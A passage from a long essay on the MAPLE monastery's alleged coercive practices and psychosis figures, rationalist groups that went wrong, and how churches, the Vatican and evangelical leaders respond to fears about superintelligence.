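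A few residents each year went on solitary retreats lasting one to three months. They lived in a small cabin, meditated for 10 to 14 hours a day, and spoke only to Forall. Residents competed for these places, and Hubbard went twice, for 39 and 77 days.

Herschel points out that short sleep, intensive teaching of doctrine and heavy social demands are common in Eastern and Western monasteries. Hubbard agrees that the stricter ones in Japan and some in the United States resemble MAPLE in this respect, but says the four other monasteries Hubbard has visited did not add public mockery or demands for total exhaustion.

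Many people gained something from the training. Hubbard's letter lists lifelong friendships, freedom from addictions, stronger character and profound spiritual experiences, and says that many residents became calmer, healthier and better at ordinary work. Hubbard still regards the community as sacred, and calls joining it the best decision and leaving it the second-best. Herschel also remains sympathetic, and thinks MAPLE is right that modern culture has forgotten what joy and love were for. The mathematician Joshua Meyers (2026), a more recent arrival, wants to help build an alternative to present-day science and technology. Meyers fears that doing this badly could produce something even worse, and entered the training to become fit for the work.

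Meyers's reason is the most modest account of how MAPLE might help and the easiest to defend, because anyone about to do something powerful has reason to examine their motives first. Herschel describes three more ambitious theories: that enlightened people will solve the technical problem of alignment, that they will bring their wisdom into the technology industry and purify it from inside, or that they will somehow resolve the incentives behind the AI race. Herschel calls the first "mostly just silly" and doubts the second. The third restates the problem without explaining how enlightened people would solve it. Other accounts include the religion for cyborgs and the cyborg guru.

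These plans require different skills. Solving alignment takes mathematics and experiments, changing an industry takes contacts in it, and changing the incentives takes political influence. Long meditation may help with any of these, but it does not replace them. An organisation that can switch theories when somebody objects also finds it hard to notice that it is failing.

### What Hubbard alleges

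According to the letter's opening, Hubbard left in September 2023 with seven others, including the executive director. The letter groups its allegations under four headings: control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. These headings come from Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church who went on to counsel people leaving such groups.

Some of the allegations concern how Forall used his authority. Hubbard quotes him as telling the community, "This is a dictatorship, and I'm the dictator." When residents questioned a sudden decision to concentrate on AI, he reportedly compared them to workers at McDonald's, who could flip the burgers or quit. Once, after a resident nodded off during a talk, he allegedly made everybody stare at his face for the remaining 90 minutes and had the whole room stand up and sit down whenever someone looked away, which Hubbard says happened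 about 20 times.

Others concern the response to criticism. In January 2022, at Forall's request, a resident trained as a therapist interviewed eleven former trainees. The resulting report described powerful retreats and close friendships, but also panic attacks, hospital visits and severe distress caused by Forall's teachings on the collapse of society. Hubbard says that Forall never replied to the report's author and told the community months later that the report "lacked clarity". In 2023 former members sent the board a 50-page report. Two board members resigned, and two of Forall's former students replaced them. Shinzen Young, a well-known meditation teacher who had helped found MAPLE, asked Forall to speak to trainees less often about apocalypse. According to Hubbard, Forall responded by attacking Young's integrity in front of everyone, and Young's formal affiliation with MAPLE ended.

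Hubbard also writes that residents learned to treat distrust of Forall as a delusion and to return their attention to the breath whenever they felt it. Forall allegedly told the community that people who left early were traitors or were protecting their weaknesses. Residents were free to leave, but they could lose their home, friends and reputation if they did. The sociologist Janja Lalich, whom Hubbard cites, calls this "bounded choice".

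A more serious allegation came in December 2021, when a former apprentice at MAPLE's Californian branch wrote publicly that the branch's executive director had sexually assaulted her, and that the organisation had pressed her to sign a letter calling the encounter consensual. Hubbard believes her, and admits helping the organisation at the time. Hubbard flew out to keep her calm, won her trust over ten days, and then got her to sign a legal waiver without reading it. To Hubbard, this felt like "competent execution of a task" at the time. Hubbard had accepted the leaders' account of her as unstable, and so saw her anger as a symptom. The confession is persuasive because it counts against Hubbard, and it shows how a considerate person could do such a thing without feeling cruel.

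### MAPLE's reply, and a dispute about method

MAPLE has published an official response, and Goldenberg has written a long defence that calls the harsh criticisms "spurious or confused". Goldenberg plans to leave within months and says that staying silent would have been easier, which counts in the defence's favour, but after five years at MAPLE Goldenberg also has reason to hope the time was well spent. Hubbard has interests too, since friends, including two people who run LessWrong, covered Hubbard's living costs during the writing. Hubbard says these friends did not guide the conclusions.

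Herschel is perhaps the best witness, having defended MAPLE against earlier critics. Commenting on the letter, herschel wrote that its factual claims seemed broadly true, though many details were new, and objected mainly to its tone and to what some passages implied. A year earlier, herschel had written that MAPLE traumatises nearly all its members at least a little, and that most arrive already traumatised and leave in about the same state.

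However, herschel disagrees about method. Hassan's model lists practices such as rigid schedules, little sleep and intensive teaching. Under the model, these practices count against a monastery even if it has good reasons for them, so herschel thinks that using the model assumes the conclusion. Scholars of new religions have made similar complaints for decades. In the 1980s the sociologist Eileen Barker studied people who attended the Unification Church's recruitment workshops in Britain and found that about nine in ten did not join, so the Church's influence on them was far from irresistible.

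Commenters answered that herschel's defence would also excuse Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997 believing they would board a spaceship, because they too behaved reasonably if one accepts their premises. Another commenter offered a test that relies on neither Hassan's list nor a secular outlook, which is whether MAPLE's practices serve its stated goal of reducing the danger from AI. The commenter argued that exhausted people who are afraid to disagree with their leader are unlikely to do good research on AI safety or anything else. This seems right, and the test would still apply if all of MAPLE's beliefs about extinction were true.

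### Five cases among thirty-five residents

Hubbard personally knows five residents who, in Hubbard's judgement, had some form of psychosis during or after the training. Two needed involuntary hospital treatment. The letter divides these five cases by "about thirty-five residents" to get a rate of about 14%, and compares this with a lifetime rate of about 3% among American adults.

The 35 seems to be the number of people living at MAPLE at one time, since the letter gives about 30 residents in May 2020 and about 35 at the peak. But people kept leaving and others replaced them, so many more than 35 had a chance to become one of the five. If the monastery always had 35 residents during Hubbard's three and a half years, then:

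number of people who lived there = 35 × (1 + 3.5 / average stay in years)

| Average stay | People who lived there | Five cases as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody left | 35 | 14.3% |
| 2 years | 96 | 5.2% |
| 1 year | 158 | 3.2% |
| 6 months | 280 | 1.8% |

The letter doesn't give the average stay, so any of these figures could be close to the truth. Even if the denominator is 35, five cases are too few to estimate the rate more precisely than roughly 5% to 30%.

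The periods don't match either. Hubbard counts cases over about five years, because some people fell ill after Hubbard had left, but counts residents over three and a half. The 3% is a lifetime rate, which would be 0.25% in any five years if spread evenly over sixty adult years. Psychosis tends to begin in early adulthood, and MAPLE's residents are mostly in their twenties and thirties, so a fair comparison would use a figure higher than 0.25% but still well below 3%. Using the lifetime rate makes MAPLE look safer than it should, because a five-year rate of 2% looks low next to 3% but might be several times the normal rate.

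People who want to meditate for ten hours a day in a remote cabin may also differ from the general population in ways that affect their risk, and herschel says that most arrive traumatised. The right comparison would be with people on equally intensive retreats elsewhere. Hubbard may not have heard about every case, and some of the five may not have been psychosis, since the count rests on a friend's impressions rather than diagnoses. Hubbard admits to being unsure about some of them.

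The 14% figure is therefore not usable, and calculating a better one would require a list of everyone who stayed, with dates and medical histories. The two involuntary admissions are serious whatever the rate. If MAPLE does attract vulnerable people, that may explain part of the illness, but it also strengthens MAPLE's duty to screen newcomers and let them sleep.

### Other groups that meant to save the world

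MAPLE recruits partly among rationalists, and several groups that formed in the rationalist community have ended badly. Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk, 2025). Brennan argues that Yudkowsky's early essays seem to promise an art of thinking that will make readers brilliant and admit them to a small elite deciding humanity's future. Some newcomers therefore hope that a trustworthy authority will remake their minds and give them a part in the plan. Most find a community of ordinary people doing their best without a clear plan. Anyone who still claims to have one can easily recruit the newcomers who are disappointed.

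Leverage Research began in 2011 as an institute for studying psychology to improve the world. Its staff spent long sessions examining one another's minds, sometimes with a supervisor acting as something like a therapist. A commenter on Hubbard's letter recalls that the staff first spoke of "demons" as a metaphor, took the word more and more literally, and ended up trying to exorcise them. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader's former partners accused him of abuse. Herschel considers the camp much more clearly harmful than MAPLE, but reports that former members felt outsiders had misunderstood what was good about it. The Zizians, named after their leader's pseudonym, broke with the main rationalist organisations and lived apart from them. Reporters have linked the group to six violent deaths.

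Thousands of people believe that AI is dangerous and live ordinary lives, so that belief doesn't distinguish these groups from harmless ones. Living together doesn't either. Around 2010 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, housed young visitors at Benton House in Santa Clara, California. They too thought that humanity's survival might depend on their work, and the house never became notorious for anything of this kind. But their stays were limited, so they had less to fear from a quarrel with their hosts.

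The harmful groups focused on their members' own minds and withdrew from other people. A team writing software or organising a conference soon learns of its mistakes, but when a group works mainly on its members' minds, its leader can interpret almost any result as progress, even a breakdown. Hubbard says this happened at MAPLE, where people described distress as a sign that the training was working. Losing touch with friends outside the group is dangerous because they would normally object to such interpretations.

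Power also matters. Someone with an unreasonable employer still has a home and friends to go back to after work. At MAPLE, by Hubbard's account, Forall was in effect the residents' employer, landlord, confessor and judge of their sanity, so few people could risk concluding that he was wrong.

Ten interviews can suggest explanations like these but can't confirm them. Brennan started with groups that were already notorious, and it is always possible to find some difference afterward between groups that went wrong and groups that didn't. A proper test would follow many small groups over time to see which went wrong. The explanations do fit what is known about abuse in families, churches and sports teams whose members don't expect the world to end.

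Learning about AI risk may make people easier to exploit. A commenter on Hubbard's letter cites a list of things it often disrupts, including people's belief that they deserve rest and free time, their hobbies, and their confidence that ordinary morality still applies. Someone who has lost all of these may accept a schedule they would once have found ridiculous.

### When the stakes excuse everything

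Hubbard alleges that Forall would accept trauma severe enough to keep a student out of work for life, and that he once asked a roomful of residents what proportion of traumatised students would be acceptable: "is it 20%? 50%? 100%!?!" Herschel, who was not there, defends the thought behind the question, arguing that we should be more willing to accept modest harm to people when the alternative is extinction. Herschel compares this to special forces soldiers, who come home traumatised, and says nobody reasonable calls that unacceptable under all circumstances.

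The reasoning is a multiplication. Suppose that a monastery lowers the risk of human extinction by one in ten million:

0.0000001 × 8,000,000,000 people = 800 lives saved on average

On these figures, the monastery could ruin the lives of several hundred students and still do more good than harm, and including future generations would raise that number enormously. A commenter on herschel's post called this reasoning "Pascal's abuser", after the mugging that Speyer described at the Solstice. Someone does obvious harm, claims a tiny chance of saving the world, and concludes that the harm is fine.

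Nobody can measure one chance in ten million, or even tell whether the true figure is above or below zero, since a monastery that injures its students might remove capable people from useful work and make everyone else who worries about AI look foolish. The student is certain to be harmed for a benefit that is only a guess, usually made by the person who wants permission to go ahead. Any other group with a plan could also use the same calculation. Leverage and MAPLE could each have used it to justify their methods, although neither believed in the other's plan.

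An army has a record of what its training achieves, and it answers to a government. It also tries to limit injuries to recruits, whereas someone who thinks success requires trauma has little reason to look for a less harmful method. Herschel also came to doubt the comparison, and suggested a start-up company or competitive bodybuilding instead, meaning a very hard project that has a small chance of a huge reward but usually ends in burnout and some psychological damage. Herschel added that MAPLE doesn't tell applicants about the damage, which is hard to reconcile with herschel's claim in the original post that MAPLE is careful about informed consent.

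A good first safeguard would be to tell applicants how many people left early, how many became ill and what critics have written. Independent people should run the complaints process and hold a majority on the board, so that the leader doesn't handle complaints about their own conduct. Anyone who will spend weeks alone needs a medical check beforehand and someone other than the teacher to talk to during that time. Residents should keep their outside friends and enough money to leave on a day's notice.

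A group also needs some rules that it won't reconsider case by case, like the ban on unethical acts of desperation in Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity". It has to set them in advance because people in an emergency can always find a reason why their case is different. Such a rule might occasionally forbid something that would have helped, but this is a small drawback, since many people have been sure they were the exception and few of them prevented a catastrophe.

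A commenter on herschel's post suggested a gentler kind of monastery, which would recruit people who had always wanted to live in one and happened to care about existential risk. It would promise them a good life and no particular effect on history, so it would have every reason to stop if it began to hurt them. People can already arrange something similar for themselves. Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* (2025) describes how Chris Scammell came to London in 2022 to work at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, and moved into a Tibetan Buddhist monastery in the middle of the city. His job and his place at the monastery were separate, so he could have left either one and kept the other.

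## How established religions answer

Most religious people who worry about AI are in a position like Scammell's. They belong to a tradition with its own account of what life is for, and they don't expect AI to supply a better one. Many of their leaders think AI needs firm restraint, and some would forbid superintelligence for now. But they base these views on duties they already had, so they don't need AI, or the fight against it, to give their lives a purpose.

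*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 doctrinal note on AI, warns that as society loses touch with God, "some are tempted to turn to AI in search of meaning or fulfillment", as quoted by the National Catholic Reporter. The note calls treating AI as godlike a form of idolatry. It says AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, and that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, because humans made it. Shanahan and Singler's work supports this last point, since they could trace their chatbot Buddha's imagery to things people had written.

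The Reporter's columnist suggests that people treating AI as godlike may be a greater threat now than godlike AI itself. These are separate dangers, though, and refusing to worship a superintelligence would not protect anyone from it.

The Vatican's argument against looking to AI for fulfilment also applies to people who look for it in stopping AI. Tillich, whose broad definition of religion would cover both groups, thought idolatry meant treating a lesser concern as the ultimate one. A Christian who agrees can work hard to prevent extinction, because God loves the people who would die, without making that work the purpose of life. An atheist can accept part of the argument. Anyone who wants humanity to survive presumably values something humans do, such as raising children or making music, and these were worth doing before anybody feared AI.

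### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical or formal letter of papal teaching, is dated 15 May 2026. Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on industrial workers, on the same date in 1891, and the present pope chose his name partly with that encyclical in mind. Leo XIV returned to the subject of AI on 30 October in an address to AI researchers, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). The Vatican's bioethics academy and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) co-sponsored the meeting, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026).

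In a passage of the encyclical that he read to the researchers, Leo says that artificial intelligences have no experiences and no body. They don't go through joy and pain or mature in relationships, and they don't know from within what love, work, friendship and responsibility mean. On this account, a person's worth doesn't come from outperforming anyone, so a human life would be worth as much as before even if a superintelligence could beat humans at every mental task. That is a good answer to the Americans who told Rainie and Anderson that AI would undermine our sense of purpose, if they fear becoming worthless, but it is less help to someone who enjoyed being useful.

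Leo treats it as settled that the machines have no experience, which some philosophers would dispute. Even if he is right, that does little to reduce the danger, because a system can pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything. He does recognise the danger, and told the researchers that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately predict or control.

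He also said that the future of AI is not predetermined. People make the technology, so they are responsible for guiding it, changing it and, when necessary, refusing some of its uses. Accelerationists who think the universe favours ever more capable intelligence would disagree, and so would anyone who considers extinction inevitable. Leo objects to treating development as a race, because people who watch only the finishing line forget those left behind. But he doesn't regard AI as evil in itself, and he wants the poor to share in the medicine, knowledge and opportunities it brings.

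He demands that humans keep effective and informed control over decisions about life, liberty and the use of force. He urged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He opposes legal personhood for AI because it could leave an injured person facing a faceless entity instead of someone responsible.

Leo's last point, which he called perhaps the most urgent, was that people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. Ord's appeal to humanity also lacks institutions to carry it out. The Holy See might help by bringing negotiators together, although it cannot inspect data centres. It has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states, but has long lacked them with China.

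In July, more than 200 academics, innovators and Nobel laureates signed a declaration in Rome after a Vatican summit on AI security. Adibuah quotes their call to "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" in *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration*. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who considered the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value would depend on what governments did next.

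### The Rome statement and its signatories

Christian and Jewish leaders met in Rome in October 2025 as guests of the American Security Foundation and signed a joint statement on AI. They asked for AI to be accurate, transparent, private and secure, and to serve human dignity and the common good. Few companies would openly reject these principles, but the signatories also wanted independent evaluation of AI and, according to the National Association of Evangelicals, safeguards against it replacing human relationships and spiritual authorities.

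Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes a statement whose signatories say that "we must refuse to idolize or worship AI, no matter its achievements". They also draw a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is safe and controllable and the broader public wants it.

Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, explained why he signed in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), written for the Wall Street Journal. In the ancient Near East, he writes, the idea of an image of God justified the power of kings. Genesis extends that status to everyone, "slave and sovereign" alike. Kim credits this belief with shaping the most consequential moral arguments in Western history. He thinks markets won't protect children, truth or dignity by themselves,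 and he wants lawmakers to consult religious communities because they have spent millennia on these concerns.

The history only partly supports Kim. British abolitionists drew on such beliefs, but slaveholders also read Genesis, and Christians took many centuries to agree on what it required of them. Kim also describes good regulation as "a guardrail, not a brake". That fits the five principles, but the red line he signed on superintelligence is a brake, even if it would stop only one kind of AI.

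Kristine Torjesen signed on behalf of BioLogos, a Christian organisation concerned with science. She said that Christians have to love their neighbours, protect the vulnerable and care for God's creation, and that AI makes all of this harder to do well. She would still have these duties without AI.

The signatories pointed out that more than six billion people are religious, but they themselves were Christians and Jews. A broader group had signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in Hiroshima in July 2024. Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* reports that it included leaders from 11 religions, among them Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus. The Pontifical Academy for Life drew up this separate document in 2020, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign it. It deals with issues such as transparency, bias and privacy rather than superintelligence.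 A Muslim organisation, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, helped to organise the Hiroshima meeting.

Buddhists don't generally believe in a creator, so they can't defend human dignity as Kim does, by saying that God made us in his image. But they could sign the Call because it is about conduct. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that the thinkers who prepared the ground for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". Such agreement works well enough for privacy. It may break down over questions such as what we would owe a conscious machine, because Buddhists extend moral concern to all sentient beings, while Kim's argument covers only humans.

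### Pastors organise

American evangelicals began their response with a 2025 letter to Donald Trump, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, which FLI hosts on its website. They called him "the AI President" and asked him to preserve the country's lead while developing AI safely. The Christian Post quotes their worry about "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that no one knows how to control".

By 2026, campaigners were recruiting ordinary pastors. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* invites them to a first open call on 23 June and offers a handbook with ideas for sermons, a benediction and an eight-week course for small groups. Members don't have to say anything in public or endorse a policy. The organisers compare pastors to the prophet Ezekiel, whom God appointed as a watchman, although these pastors have to rely on others to describe a danger that a watchman could see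 for himself. The organisers admit that some joined without knowing what an LLM was (a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots).

Much of that description comes from secular campaigners. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that FLI's representatives gave the letter to journalists. FLI later co-sponsored the October meeting at the Vatican. Churches gain expertise from this arrangement, and campaigners gain an audience. But it means the number of religious statements on superintelligence, including the faith groups' signatures on the Pro-Human AI Declaration, overstates how many religious bodies reached their position independently.

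Other churches are still debating the merits of AI. United Methodist News' *Summit probes the danger and benefits of AI* (2026) reports that more than 500 church leaders argued over them at a summit in Nashville in August. Christian Today's *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds* (2026) describes a wide gap between what pastors say is needed for responsible use and what their own congregations have in place.

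### AI in the Book of Revelation

Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, recently began a sermon with the Book of Revelation and warned his congregation that "AI wants to be God". Higgins (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *AI Has a God Problem* that Hutchinson has preached for about 50 years and now hears more anxiety about AI than about war or the economy. Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, describes an image of a beast that comes to life, speaks and demands worship, and a mark without which nobody can buy or sell. Talking machines and digital payments remind people of these passages.

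Hutchinson told Higgins that the more people project doom, the more others say "the preacher must have been right". A congregation that thinks this way takes bad news about AI as evidence for the Bible. Michael Christensen, who grew up with sermons like these, remembers the "strange comfort" of thinking that the faithful few might escape. People who expect to be rescued have less reason to prevent the disaster. The nineteenth-century evangelist Dwight Moody put saving people before repairing the world when he compared it to a wrecked ship and said that God had given him a lifeboat and told him to save all he could.

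Some evidence suggests that such beliefs reduce support for political action. The political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found that Americans who believed in the Second Coming were less likely to want government action on global warming, after accounting for their politics. But Tim LaHaye, who co-wrote the *Left Behind* novels about the end times, helped found the Moral Majority, one of the most active political movements of the 1980s. Seventh-day Adventists have expected Christ's return since the 1840s and have built hospitals and schools around the world while they wait. In *God, Humanity and AI*, a commentary on an Adventist website, Jones (2025) argues that AI gives religion "a grave responsibility".

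When believers do act, they may not try to restrain AI. The Christian Post's opinion piece *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026) promises that Jesus will have the final word, and asks how Christians can capture the technology to spread the Gospel. The investor Peter Thiel has lectured on the Antichrist, the great deceiver of the last days. Fortune (2026) discusses these lectures alongside his long effort to weaken international institutions and regulation. In leaked recordings, Thiel suggested that a modern Antichrist would want to stop science, and named Yudkowsky as an example. Unlike Hutchinson's listeners, who may suspect AI itself, Thiel's may therefore suspect the people trying to stop it.

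The New Testament scholar N. T. Wright calls the search for the Antichrist "a very American question" in The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026). A listener to his podcast had asked whether her fear of superintelligence meant her faith was too weak. Wright answered that God makes human beings responsible for the world, and that if AI offers to take over, a Christian should say no. He recommended prayer, wise leadership and responsible development. He reminded her that people in the 1950s had feared nuclear annihilation and that the great powers had agreed to avoid it.

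Wright added that God limits the damage sinful people can do. Yudkowsky wrote "Beyond the Reach of God" to deny this. It is probably the deepest disagreement between the churches and the rationalists, but it need not lead them to act differently. Christians believe that God permitted the Black Death, so even a believer who trusts that there is a limit doesn't know how much suffering it allows.

### Whose values should AI match?

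The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, a self-described Darwinian atheist, argues in *The religion problem in AI alignment* (2022) that alignment researchers may need religious people more than they realise. Alignment is supposed to match AI to human values, most humans are religious, and religion shapes many of their most important values. Yet in a 2019 survey, 86% of effective altruists were atheist, agnostic or non-religious.

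Miller wrote that over 80% of people are religious. The Pew Research Center has since put the figure for 2020 at about 76%, which is still a very large majority for a field to overlook. The unaffiliated share was slightly higher than in 2010.

Miller thinks some religious aims are unusually hard for a machine to learn. Engineers can train an AI on feedback about whether it delivered the right pizza, but not about whether it helped someone reach heaven. He concludes that engineers haven't solved alignment if they can't align AI with what a devout Christian or Muslim wants most. This standard is too strict, because an AI could help people to practise their religion without knowing whether it benefits their souls, just as a travel agent can get a pilgrim to Mecca on the right dates. One devout Christian replied that the afterlife matters relatively little to many believers, who mainly want to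 glorify God on earth.

A commenter called Zach argued that taking religion into account would change nothing in alignment research, because researchers mostly study what happens inside an AI or how to make it follow instructions, and neither depends much on what people value. Miller answered that this sounded like alignment with the secular priorities of Bay Area researchers.

Zach used "alignment" to mean getting a machine to do what somebody intends, while Miller also meant deciding whose values it should serve. Zach's problem comes first, because nobody can give a machine Hindu values without first knowing how to give it values. But companies that sell chatbots already have to make choices about values. Christian Daily International's *Beware of trusting AI, we cannot afford to outsource our thinking* discusses Anthropic's request for religious leaders to help shape its AI's morals. The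 Washington Informer mentions a gathering where Anthropic asked Christian leaders whether a chatbot could be a "child of God".

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on rationalist forums, had the opposite worry from Miller's, that an AI serving people's present religious values might lock them into false beliefs. Dai suggested that AI could instead encourage good reasoning, which might lead people to abandon those beliefs. But Dai admitted that nobody yet understands good reasoning well enough, and feared that institutions would use AI for political indoctrination. Miller replied that many believers have their own idea of good reasoning, with more room for tradition and revelation. This exchange gives believers a fair reason to want a say in decisions about AI, even if Zach is right about the daily work.

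Another commenter proposed building AI that protects each person's freedom to decide, so that people could keep practising their religions much as they do now. This is probably the best starting point, though it won't settle everything. For example, believers and atheists disagree about how much freedom a child should have to leave the family's faith, and an AI tutor would have to respond in some way if a child asked about leaving.

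Religious groups have also begun to test AI themselves. Gloo, a company that supplies technology to faith organisations, scored popular models on seven aspects of human flourishing, and Deseret News (2026) reports that they did poorly on questions of God and meaning. Gloo sells to churches, so it stands to benefit from finding that gap. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, the Rome coalition met again in Athens in May 2026 and launched Moral Compass, a project whose work will include developing tools to assess how well AI fits religious values. The designers of these tools will have to decide what a good score means when religions contradict one another.

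### What an old religion can offer

Established religions have far more members than any new movement. Hutchinson's small church alone has about four times as many people as MAPLE had at its peak. Higgins quotes an observer who says frightened people look for a voice and churches are good at giving them a way to advocate. But members don't always follow their leaders. Most American Catholics have ignored the popes on contraception for decades, and they could ignore this pope on AI.

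Older religions also have practices that many generations have tried. Some people walked out of Arnold's Solstice not knowing that an uplifting part was coming. When priests mark people's foreheads with ash on Ash Wednesday and remind them that they are dust, everyone in the church knows that Easter is about six weeks away. But the rite prepares people for their own deaths in a world that carries on, and its consolation depends on belief in the resurrection.

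An institution's age doesn't prevent abuse. Catholic bishops moved abusive priests from parish to parish for decades, even though the Church had far more rules and layers of supervision than MAPLE. The advantage of an old institution is that applicants can read a long public record of its failures before joining.

The Vatican published the Rome Call more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, although critics often call the churches slow. Churches are slower to correct themselves, and a pope could not easily withdraw an encyclical that denies machines have experiences, even if researchers found good evidence that one did. Rivalry between faiths may be a more serious problem. Miller feared that religions would race to use AI to win converts and identify heretics, which could be as dangerous as a race between countries. Religious leaders can more easily remedy their lack of technical knowledge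 by consulting researchers, as Leo did, although they still have to judge which ones to believe.

People without a religion can't get most of these benefits just by deciding that they would be useful. Heninger could work on AI safety during the week and go to church on Sunday because he believed what he heard there. Arnold had been a Catholic too, and he wrote the Solstice because he had stopped believing.

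## Does a likeness to religion discredit fears about AI?

Some critics would say that Arnold gave up one faith for another. In their view, the fear of superintelligence is an old story about the end of the world, retold in technical language, and we can treat it as we treat the other versions. Scholars of religion have carefully documented the likeness, and parts of it are hard to deny. It is much less clear what the likeness implies about the danger.

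### The likeness

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compares popular science books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Geraci, a scholar of religion, found that both groups of writers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to live there in purified bodies. In the AI books, people reach the new world by copying their minds into computers. The ancient writers relied on God to bring all this about, while the AI writers rely on evolution. Geraci's later paper *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* attributes such beliefs to apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture.

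This is good evidence about where some hopes for AI come from, but weaker evidence about fears, because the books mostly promise people a better life.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, extends the comparison to fears. It divides a typical millenarian story into six stages and finds a counterpart for each in talk about AI.

| Stage | In the older stories | In the AI story |
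|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | People are unhappy with a corrupt world | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | Someone warns of a cataclysm or a coming | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine and collapse sort the worthy from the rest | People lose their jobs and society falls into disorder |
| Existential risk | Good meets evil, with humanity's survival at stake | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity |
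| Intervention | A divine figure saves humanity | A researcher solves the alignment problem |
| Utopia | Heaven comes to earth | Abundance, life on other planets, minds that live as software |

Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But a story that ends in extinction stops at the fourth stage, as Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction would suggest. The pattern is also loose enough to fit real dangers. Thelot's example of how a secular story might go through the fourth and fifth stages is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Astronomers do track dangerous asteroids, and an impact probably killed off the dinosaurs.

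In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, gives Roko's Basilisk as an example of an AI hell. In this thought experiment, which a user called Roko posted on LessWrong, a benevolent superintelligence wants to exist as soon as possible, so it tortures forever anyone who heard about it and did not help build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, saying that it had caused some readers psychological damage. Epstein considers it a larger and more influential belief than Levandowski's church, but he doesn't estimate how many people believe it, and a thought experiment can upset people who don't believe it.

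More broadly, Epstein suggests in Nautilus that if technology is a religion, it has become the dominant faith of our time. By that definition, the engineers who build AI, the people who fear it and compulsive phone users may all belong to the same religion, so it is hard to discredit any of them for belonging to it.

Some writers see the likeness to religion as a reason for alarm. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, describes hearing Elon Musk predict that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn first took this for an economic forecast, then decided it was a religious vision of an ideal future. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, calls the people building AI worshippers of machines and takes Coxon's resignation seriously as a warning. If the people in charge of a dangerous technology expect it to save them, outsiders have more reason to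 worry.

Not all scholars who compare fears about AI to religion use the comparison to dismiss the danger. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) describes a debate in which Beth Singler compared the singularity with the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to lift the faithful up to heaven. She was asking why people keep describing AI's future as either salvation or annihilation, and did not claim that AI was safe. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, replied that politicians had failed for a decade to take the risks seriously, whatever religious language people use.

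People who think the likeness discredits the fears usually have one of three arguments in mind: that prophecies like this have always failed, that people believe them because they need to, or that the story draws attention away from more important harms.

### Failed prophecies

The argument from failed prophecies has three premises. Predictions of a certain kind have almost always been wrong, warnings about AI are predictions of that kind, and nothing else we know about AI gives us enough reason to treat them differently. Thelot supports the first premise with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected an apocalyptic event, most of them from Jewish, Christian or Muslim sources.

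In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) makes this argument to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom worry about AI. Briggs imagines a man who tells you that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years or perhaps in 20. The man says that we will have heaven on earth if we prepare properly, and that we will all die or worse if we don't. Briggs thinks that most arguments for large investments in alignment research have this form. Because every past claim of this form has been wrong, Briggs gives such arguments a weight very close to zero.

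The replies concentrated on the second premise. One commenter asked why the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new claim is, should contain only religious claims, and offered three other cases. In 1942, a physicist tells you that atomic weapons are coming. In January 2020, a doctor tells you that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province at once. In 1519, a scout tells an Aztec official that pale strangers have landed in giant boats, and the official dismisses the story because the priests are always predicting disaster.

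Another commenter changed Briggs's story so that the man can show that praying to the approaching god works, that it works better every year, and that companies have already made billions of dollars from industrialised prayer. In that case, the commenter argued, people ought to take him seriously.

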